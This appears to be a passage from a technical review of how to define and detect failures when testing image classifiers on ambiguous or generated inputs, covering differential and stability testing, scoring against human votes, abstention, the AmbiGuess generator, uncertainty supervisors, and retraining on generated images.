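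*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) gives a vision-language model a task much closer to the one testers need done. It tests systems that answer questions about pictures or decide whether a caption matches a picture. Its program alters the picture, the text or both, and collects the cases where the system's answer is no longer one of the reference answers. A separate model, Llama-4-Maverick, then receives the original input with its correct answer, along with the altered input. It classifies the correct answer as preserved or changed, classifies the altered input as invalid, or abstains. It receives the tested system's output only in a second check, so that output can't affect its first decision.

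The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures from VLTest. It found that the correct answer had changed in 14.8% of cases, and that the system's new answer was also correct in another 1.4%. For the remaining 2.1%, the input was invalid or the judge abstained.

Nine graduate students checked samples of these decisions. Two labelled each case independently, and a third settled any disagreement. For a version of SINVAD adapted to this setting, they agreed with 85% to 90% of the failures the judge had confirmed, depending on the task. Each of those figures comes from only 20 cases, so the true rate for a task could be below 70% or close to 100%. For failures found by VLTest's own image changes, they agreed with 88% to 93%, in samples about twice as large. They also agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections they checked when both the picture and the text had changed.

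The judge does much better than a validator because it checks whether the correct answer has changed. But its results may not carry over to digits. VLTest starts from photographs, and many of its edits are mild, such as changing the shade and texture of a tennis court. It also discards images that are too far from the original before testing.

The same judge's "preserved" verdicts are also less reliable when more of the images have lost their label. Suppose a judge marks as "preserved" 95% of the images that kept their label and 20% of those that lost it. If 85% of the images kept their label, 96% of its "preserved" verdicts are right. If only 35% did, as in the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, that falls to 72%. For SINVAD's house numbers, where about 6% kept their label, it would be 23%.

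Duan and colleagues also warn that showing the judge the original answer may bias it towards "preserved", and the errors that the students found included missed changes. Hiding that answer and asking the judge to name the class would avoid this bias. But the judge would lose a useful reference and might make more mistakes on blurred or unfamiliar objects.

The judge's four verdicts don't include "ambiguous". If half of people see a 4 and half see a 9, both "preserved" and "changed" are misleading, and "abstain" could mean either that the image is ambiguous or that the model can't read it. The students' labels don't show which images are ambiguous either, because a third person turned each split into a single answer. A tester could ask the model to estimate what share of people would choose each class and compare its estimates with real votes, ideally about 50 per image, as in CIFAR-10H.

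## What counts as a failure when no single label is right?

Fifty votes on an image can show that people disagree about its label, but the tester still has to decide what the classifier should have done. Suppose 55% of people call an image a 9 and 45% call it a 4. One classifier gives 9 a probability of 0.52 and 4 a probability of 0.48. Another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Both output 9, but the second gives it a probability far above the share of people who chose it.

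Testers can use several alternatives to a single expected label. The table shows how each applies to both classifiers. The limits of 0.2 and 0.9 are only examples.

| What counts as a failure | Output 0.52 / 0.48 | Output 0.99 / 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction differs from the expected label, which is 9 | Pass | Pass |
| The prediction differs from the expected label, which is 4 | Fail | Fail |
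| The two classifiers predict different classes | Pass | Pass |
| The prediction differs from the one on the seed, a clear 9 | Pass | Pass |
| The prediction differs from the one on the seed, a clear 4 | Fail | Fail |
| The prediction is neither 4 nor 9 | Pass | Pass |
| The probability of a 9 is more than 0.2 away from the share of votes | Pass | Fail |
| The system gives an answer although people are split (it abstains if its top probability is below 0.9) | Pass | Fail |

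Only the last two rules distinguish the classifiers. Under the rules that refer to a seed or an expected label, the same image and output can count as a failure or not, depending on where the search started.

### When two classifiers disagree

Differential testing gives the same image to two classifiers and counts a failure when their predictions differ. It needs no label, and there is a simple argument for it. If exactly one class is right, two different answers can't both be right, so at least one classifier has made an error. (The test doesn't reveal which one, and it misses any error that both make.)

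If 4 and 9 are both acceptable answers, one classifier can output 4 and the other 9 without either being wrong, so their disagreement doesn't prove that one made an error. The test also ignores how far apart their outputs are. Outputs of 0.52 and 0.48 for the label 9 count as a disagreement, although they are almost the same, while 0.52 and 0.99 count as agreement.

In *CIT4DNN*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) use differential testing on images from unusual parts of a VAE's latent space. Their program divides each latent number's range into 20 intervals that are equally likely under a normal distribution. It then chooses vectors so that every feasible combination of intervals for any three latent numbers occurs at least once. A tester can restrict the vectors to very short or very long ones to get what Dola and colleagues call rare inputs. About one random vector in 10,000 falls in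 their rarest region.

The next table compares the most common 99% of the latent space with that region. The first column of figures is an upper limit on how often the classifiers can disagree on real images, calculated from their published accuracies. If two classifiers get 1% and 2% of the test images wrong, they can't disagree on more than 3% of them.

| Dataset | Most disagreement possible on real test images | Disagreement in the common region | Disagreement in the rarest region |
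|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.2% | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 18.6% | 24.6% |

Dola and colleagues conclude that faults become denser as inputs become rarer. But the same pattern would appear if rare vectors more often decoded into images that people can't label. Even in the common region, the classifiers disagreed on at least twice as many MNIST images as they could have on real digits, so the generated images must differ from real ones in some way that affects the classifiers. They could be clear to people but hard to classify, or unclear to people as well.

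The researchers looked at random samples and computed realism scores only for the common region, and they report no human labels for the faults. They expect vectors too far from the usual range to produce images unlike the training data. For MNIST, labelling a hundred disagreements from each region would show how much of the rise from 5% to 20% comes from real errors.

LATTE, which moves each seed part of the way towards an image of another class, has a two-model mode with the same rule. Two MNIST classifiers disagreed on its images 2,756 times out of 10,000, although they can disagree on at most 2.3% of the real test images. We should expect this even from two good classifiers if their boundaries between 4 and 9 are in slightly different places and LATTE produces many images that fall between those boundaries.

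Duan and colleagues recommend the two-model test particularly when the true label may be ambiguous or unavailable. This is good advice when the label is unavailable, since the image may still have exactly one right answer that nobody has recorded. But the argument for treating disagreement as evidence of an error no longer applies when the label is ambiguous.

Disagreement between classifiers can be useful without proving an error. In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) search a GAN's latent space for images on which two similarly accurate classifiers differ, and they call these images "triggering inputs" instead of faults. A company choosing between two classifiers, or checking a compressed copy against the original, wants to know where their behaviour differs. The researchers also use the images to train a program that decides which of two classifiers to trust on a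 given input. Training it requires knowing which classifier was right, so the oracle problem returns. They also warn that invalid inputs can distort the comparison and that people often have to check for them.

### When a small change alters the prediction

Stability testing, which is LATTE's one-model mode, needs only one classifier. A failure occurs when the classifier's prediction on the altered image differs from its prediction on the seed. For each of the six classifiers in the experiment, LATTE found at least one changed prediction for every one of the 100 correctly classified seeds.

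The argument for counting these changes as failures is that they show a system is unreliable even when nobody knows the right label. If a cheque reader outputs 4, then 9 after a change the customer would never notice, one of the two answers is presumably wrong. Even if the digit really is ambiguous, a bank would not want the amount to depend on a speck of dust. Duan and colleagues claim no more than this. They say that changed predictions are not "definitive semantic errors" and acknowledge that some may come from images near an ambiguous prediction.

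The objection to stability tests is that a prediction should change where the class changes. Even a perfect classifier has to switch somewhere between a clear 4 and a clear 9, so some pair of almost identical images will get different predictions. A classifier that labels every image a 4 would pass every stability test because its prediction never changes.

A fairer stability test would compare probabilities instead of predicted classes. Suppose the share of people who see a 9 falls from 0.55 on one image to 0.45 on a slightly altered copy. One classifier's probability for a 9 falls from 0.52 to 0.48, and another's falls from 0.99 to 0.01. An ordinary stability test records a failure for both because their predicted classes change. But the first classifier's drop of 0.04 is a reasonable response to a drop of 0.10 among people, while the second's drop of 0.98 is a sign of a real defect.

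### Comparing the classifier with the votes

Instead of turning the votes into one label, a tester can score the classifier's probabilities against the whole distribution. Using q(y|x) for the share of people who give image x the label y, and σ for the classifier's softmax scores, the usual measure is the cross-entropy

−Σ q(y|x) · ln σ_y(x), summed over the classes y.

Lower is better, and the score is lowest when the probabilities equal the shares of votes.

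| Scored against | Output 0.52 / 0.48 | Output 0.99 / 0.01 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority label, 9 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0 |
| The votes, 55% and 45% | 0.69 | 2.08 | 0.69 |

Replacing the label with the votes reverses the ranking. The hesitant classifier goes from much worse to practically perfect.

The precision of this score depends on the number of votes. With about 50 votes per image, as in CIFAR-10H, the margin of error on an evenly split image is about 14 percentage points. The gap between 0.52 and 0.55 is therefore well within sampling error, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.55 is far too large to be explained by it. Two votes per image are too few for the method to work.

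Votes are also the wrong standard when the class is a fact the raters don't know. If raters split evenly between a tiger shark and a great white, the animal still belongs to one species, and a classifier that is 99% sure of the right one should not be penalized. But a generated digit has no writer whose intention could settle its class, so how it looks to people is the best standard available.

Testers can easily substitute the classifier's uncertainty for human disagreement without noticing. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) ranks test images partly by an "ambiguity score", which measures how closely the two most probable classes compete in the classifier's internal features. That may help a tester find likely errors, but the score could be low for an image whose label people are evenly split on. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) keeps uncertainty and disagreement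 separate and treats how well they match as something to measure. This seems right, since a tester who defines ambiguity by the classifier's scores cannot discover that the classifier is confident where it shouldn't be.

### Accepting more than one label

A simpler approach is to accept any label that enough people chose. Let A(x) be the set of classes with at least, say, 10% of the votes. A failure is then

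pred(x) ∉ A(x).

For the example image, A(x) contains 4 and 9, so both classifiers pass. A classifier that outputs 7 fails, whatever the seed was. The rule therefore counts real errors in which people see one of two digits and the classifier outputs a third, even though a check of the expected label classifies these cases as lost labels. When nearly everyone agrees on a label, the rule is the same as the ordinary one.

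*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) classifies an image as ambiguous whenever its annotators are not unanimous. If 51 raters each have a 1% chance of misclicking, about 40% of clear images would be classified as ambiguous. Counting a label only when at least 10% of raters choose it avoids most of these errors, but it would also reject an answer that one careful person in twelve would give.

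Accepting a set ignores confidence, which is its main weakness. A tester can fix that by having the classifier output a set too, for example the smallest group of classes whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. The uncertain classifier then returns both 4 and 9, which matches the human set, while the confident one returns only 9 and fails.

### Requiring the system to abstain

In many applications, a system doesn't have to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and asking a person costs c. If the top class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should ask whenever

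1 − p > c.

With c = 0.1, the system should request help when p is below 0.9. If we treat the votes as probabilities, answering 9 on the example image has an expected loss of 0.45, compared with 0.1 for requesting help. The hesitant classifier estimates the expected loss of answering at 0.48 and requests help. The confident one estimates it at 0.01 and answers. On this view, the confident classifier fails because it doesn't request help, even though most people would agree with its answer.

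A system that asks about every clear 9 is useless, so a tester also has to include clear images and count unnecessary requests against the system.

Weiss and colleagues give a medical example in which the proper response depends on why the system is uncertain. A program looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image contains an implant that was rare in the training data, the program should refer it to a specialist, who won't be confused by the implant and can supply a label for later training. If the image is of a familiar kind but doesn't contain enough information to decide, a specialist can't determine the answer either, so the program should report a probability so that the patient can decide about further tests. If someone uploads an image that isn't an ultrasound, the program should make no prediction and raise an alert.

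### How AmbiGuess makes ambiguous images

To test whether a system responds properly to ambiguity, a tester needs deliberately ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues built AmbiGuess to generate them. It doesn't use the classifier under test, because an image that confuses one classifier may be clear to people.

AmbiGuess trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, so no third class can lie between them in the latent space. In an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, the straight line from 0 to 7 may pass through the region for 4, and an image from that stretch would show a clear 4.

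The autoencoder is a regularised adversarial one. It has an encoder and a decoder, like a VAE, and a discriminator, like a GAN. The discriminator learns to tell encoded images from points drawn from a distribution that the researchers choose, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. If the researchers choose one cluster around (−3, 0) for the first class and another around (3, 0) for the second, the encoder learns to map each class to its own cluster. Few real images land near (0, 0), and the decoder tends to turn points from that gap into mixtures of the two digits.

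The program then samples as follows:

1. It takes the rectangle between the two clusters and divides it into a grid.
2. It uses the discriminator to estimate how likely the centre of each cell is to belong to each class, and scales the two estimates to add up to 1.
3. It discards cells where the two probabilities differ by more than a limit.
4. It picks from the remaining cells at random, favouring those where a small step changes the decoded image a lot, and chooses a random point inside the cell. This gives more varied images.
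5. It labels the new image with its own two probabilities and discards it if they differ by more than the limit.

The two probabilities in a test image's label could differ by at most 0.25, so the most uneven label was 62.5% to 37.5%. For training images the limit was 0.4, which allowed 70% to 30%. The researchers trained 20 autoencoders per pair of classes, discarded those that had trained badly, and made 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

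### Are the images really ambiguous?

Weiss and colleagues checked the images mainly with other classifiers. They trained four kinds of network on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images, then measured how often the supposedly more likely class ranked first (top-1), how often it ranked in the first two (top-2), and how often the two highest-ranked classes were the intended pair (top-pair). An ideal classifier should score a little over 50% on the first measure and close to 100% on the other two.

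| Test images and training data | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous MNIST, mixed training | 53% | 98% | 95% |
| Ambiguous MNIST, ordinary training only | 42% | 64% | 32% |
| Ambiguous Fashion-MNIST, mixed training | 51% | 94% | 87% |
| Ambiguous Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training only | 32% | 49% | 14% |

Networks trained on a mix of ordinary digits and thousands of AmbiGuess images scored very well. This shows that a network can learn which two classes each image was meant to show, but not that people would see both. Networks trained only on ordinary digits ranked the two intended classes highest for just a third of the images. The researchers expected lower scores here because the images are unfamiliar to these networks as well as ambiguous. That may fully explain the low scores, but we can't rule out from them that many of the images don't look much like either digit.

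The researchers also looked through 300 random images per dataset and considered only a few of the MNIST images clearly unambiguous or invalid. In one of those, the discriminator assigned a high probability to 1 because of a faint line inside a plain 0. For clothing, they admit that most pairs of classes can't produce realistic ambiguity, and many images look like two overlaid items. They left a proper experiment with human raters to future work, so AmbiGuess's probabilities are a discriminator's estimates, not shares of human votes.

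Even so, AmbiGuess is probably an improvement on the older AmbiguousMNIST. That dataset consists of digits generated with a VAE and filtered using measures of a classifier's uncertainty, so anyone who uses it has to trust that uncertainty. Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of its images have unambiguous labels. The dataset is still popular. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes Dirty-MNIST, which includes it, as the primary community standard for testing one family of networks on the two main kinds of uncertainty.

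*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) collects human judgments for both ordinary MNIST digits and AmbiguousMNIST, whose original labels came from sampling a classifier's softmax scores. It also reports 1,392 duplicates among the 12,000 ambiguous images it considered. The same study would be worth doing for AmbiGuess.

### Which supervisors notice ambiguity

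A supervisor is a program that runs alongside a classifier and flags inputs for which the classifier's answer may be unreliable. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 of them. Eleven use the classifier's softmax scores or how much its predictions vary. Some of these need only a single run, while others repeat the run with random neurons switched off or combine 20 separately trained networks. Another, Dissector, checks whether the classifier's inner layers support its final answer. Three "surprise" measures compare the classifier's internal activations with those for training images. The last uses a VAE's reconstruction error, the idea behind SelfOracle.

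The researchers measured each supervisor by its AUC-ROC, the probability that it gives a random problem image a higher alarm score than a random ordinary one. An AUC-ROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the MNIST results for four typical supervisors.

| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted (e.g. by noise) | Clothing instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the softmax scores | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
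| Dissector | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Surprise (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| VAE reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The softmax-based supervisors were good at detecting ambiguity and mediocre at everything else, while the surprise measures and the VAE were poor at detecting ambiguity and better at the rest. On Fashion-MNIST, the spread of the softmax scores reached 0.92 for ambiguous images, compared with 0.53 for the VAE. All three surprise measures scored below 0.5 on both datasets, so they usually rated an ambiguous image as less surprising than an ordinary one. These results agree with the earlier finding that VAE-based validators failed to reject ambiguous digits after a latent-space search.

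However, the figure of 0.97 may partly reflect image style rather than ambiguity. The classifiers' training data again included AmbiGuess images, which all came from a decoder and had divided labels, while the real digits had single labels. A network could therefore learn to be unsure about any image with the slightly smooth look of a decoded one, and the supervisor would appear to detect ambiguity. Adding clear digits from the same decoders would test this. There is some evidence that style doesn't fully explain the result, because networks trained only on ordinary digits also had much more evenly spread scores on the ambiguous images than on ordinary ones (an average entropy of 0.73 against 0.10).

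The result is compatible with the same researchers' earlier inspection, in which only 18 of the 300 least certain MNIST test images looked ambiguous. Separating ambiguous digits from ordinary ones is a different task from separating them from other images that make a classifier unsure. Ambiguous digits are also so rare in the real test set that even a good detector will flag mostly other images.

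*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) provides better evidence because it uses photographs of faces and real disagreement among annotators about the expression. It splits a classifier's uncertainty into a part that comes from the image itself (aleatoric) and a part that comes from unfamiliarity (epistemic). Aleatoric uncertainty identified the faces with the most disagreement with an AUC-ROC of 0.897, and epistemic uncertainty did so with 0.861. Either score was therefore enough to find contested faces among ordinary ones, but the system needed both to separate contested faces, which it should pass to a person, from pictures of the wrong kind, which it should reject.

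*Logit Disagreement* (2025) reports the same limitation with digits, where the spread of the softmax scores can't efficiently separate a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits from pictures of clothing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, for questions put to language models, adding an ambiguity signal improved error prediction even when the predictor already had every other uncertainty measure in the study. So a system that has to respond differently to ambiguous and invalid images needs at least two detectors.

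### What boundary images can reveal

A search that ends between two classes can be informative even if none of its images is an error. Weiss and colleagues point out that a good classifier's boundary should run through the images that people find ambiguous. A tester can therefore check the boundary's position by showing people images from it. If the classifier's output for an image is 0.52/0.48, a 55/45 vote is evidence that the boundary is in the right place there, and a 95/5 vote is evidence that it isn't.

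Kang and colleagues found a use for SINVAD that needs no votes. They corrupted training data to test whether the search could reveal the damage. On MNIST, they chose three pairs of digits that the classifier seldom confuses (0 and 1, 2 and 5, 6 and 7), mixed up a proportion α of the labels within each pair, and trained a new network for each value of α. They then used SINVAD to try to turn images of one digit into images that the network would classify as the other.

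The researchers subtracted the success rate for a network trained on clean labels from the rate for the network trained on mislabelled data. With clean labels, for example, the search turned a 0 into a "1" in only 182 of 1,000 attempts, so the rate had plenty of room to rise. For comparison, they measured how often the network made the same confusion on real test images. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the amount of mislabelling.

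| Dataset | Mislabelling up to 10%, SINVAD | Mislabelling up to 10%, test error | Heavier mislabelling included, SINVAD | Heavier mislabelling included, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.877 | 0.525 | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-32 | 0.829 | 0.454 | 0.911 | 0.930 |

SINVAD tracked light mislabelling much better, but this advantage disappeared once about 20% or more of the labels were mixed up. This is probably because a network trained with 5% of its 0s labelled as 1s still recognises nearly every real 0, since the correct labels far outnumber the wrong ones. But its boundary may move closer to the 0s, through a region where the test set has few images. Test error would then barely change, while the search would have less distance to cover before reaching the boundary.

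The same search runs on both networks, and only the difference in its success rate counts, so it doesn't matter here whether people would call the final images 0s, 1s or neither. This is the best argument for collecting boundary images that nobody can label.

The experiment assumes that a network trained on clean labels is available for comparison. A developer who suspects bad labels usually doesn't have one, and a high success rate between 4 and 9 is normal even with clean labels. Comparing each pair with an earlier release of the classifier might work if the earlier data were cleaner. The study also covers only three pairs per dataset, and a developer can't work out from a correlation how high the success rate must rise before it is worth investigating.

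### Retraining on generated images

Developers often want to add reported failures to the training data so that the classifier stops making the same mistakes. If the images keep the seed's label, some of those labels will be wrong, and others will assign a single class to images that people find ambiguous.

For a group of similar images, let r be the share with the label 4 and 1 − r the share with the label 9. The training loss for giving them a probability p of being a 4 is

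−r · ln p − (1 − r) · ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = r. The classifier learns the mixture of labels that it sees. If a group of contested images comes half from searches that started at a 4 and half from searches that started at a 9, it learns to be undecided, which is about right. If every search started from a 9, it learns that they are all certainly 9s, and the boundary moves into the territory of the 4s. Developers who retrain on seed labels should therefore at least start as many searches from one side as from the other.

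Balanced seeds don't correct the labels of images that have changed class, but the effect of those wrong labels depends on how many correctly labelled images surround them. MNIST has around 6,000 training images of each digit. If 84 typical 4s are added with the label 9, they make up only 1.4% of the images labelled 9 and will barely affect the classifier. In the sparse region between the classes, 84 wrong labels could easily outnumber the right ones.

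Studies of label noise suggest that the pattern of wrong labels matters as much as their number. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found that labelling errors are hardest to learn from when they depend on what the image looks like. According to *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), models also do substantially worse with human labellers' mistakes than with randomly flipped labels. The wrong labels from a latent-space search also depend on what the image looks like, since they collect among images that fall between two classes.

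*Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), however, found that wrong labels from the web harmed networks much less than artificial ones, so realistic noise isn't always worse. But a web search can return pictures that have nothing to do with the class, and these are less likely to move the boundary between 4 and 9 than 4s labelled as 9s. None of these three studies retrained a classifier on generated tests, so they are only indirect evidence.

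Ambiguous images seem to do little harm when the training data present them as ambiguous. When Weiss and colleagues added their 20,000 images to the training set, average accuracy on ordinary images rose from 88.37% to 88.43% on Fashion-MNIST and fell from 97.42% to 96.98% on MNIST. They call the MNIST loss negligible, though it means about 17% more errors. They still advise giving ambiguous images the lowest priority, or leaving them out, when the aim is to improve the classifier.

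Accuracy on the ordinary test set is a poor way to detect damage from retraining. In the SINVAD experiment, it changed little until a large share of the labels was wrong. A developer could instead train one copy of the classifier on the seeds' labels and another on the share of human votes each label received, then compare them on a separate set of human-labelled images, many of them from near the boundary.
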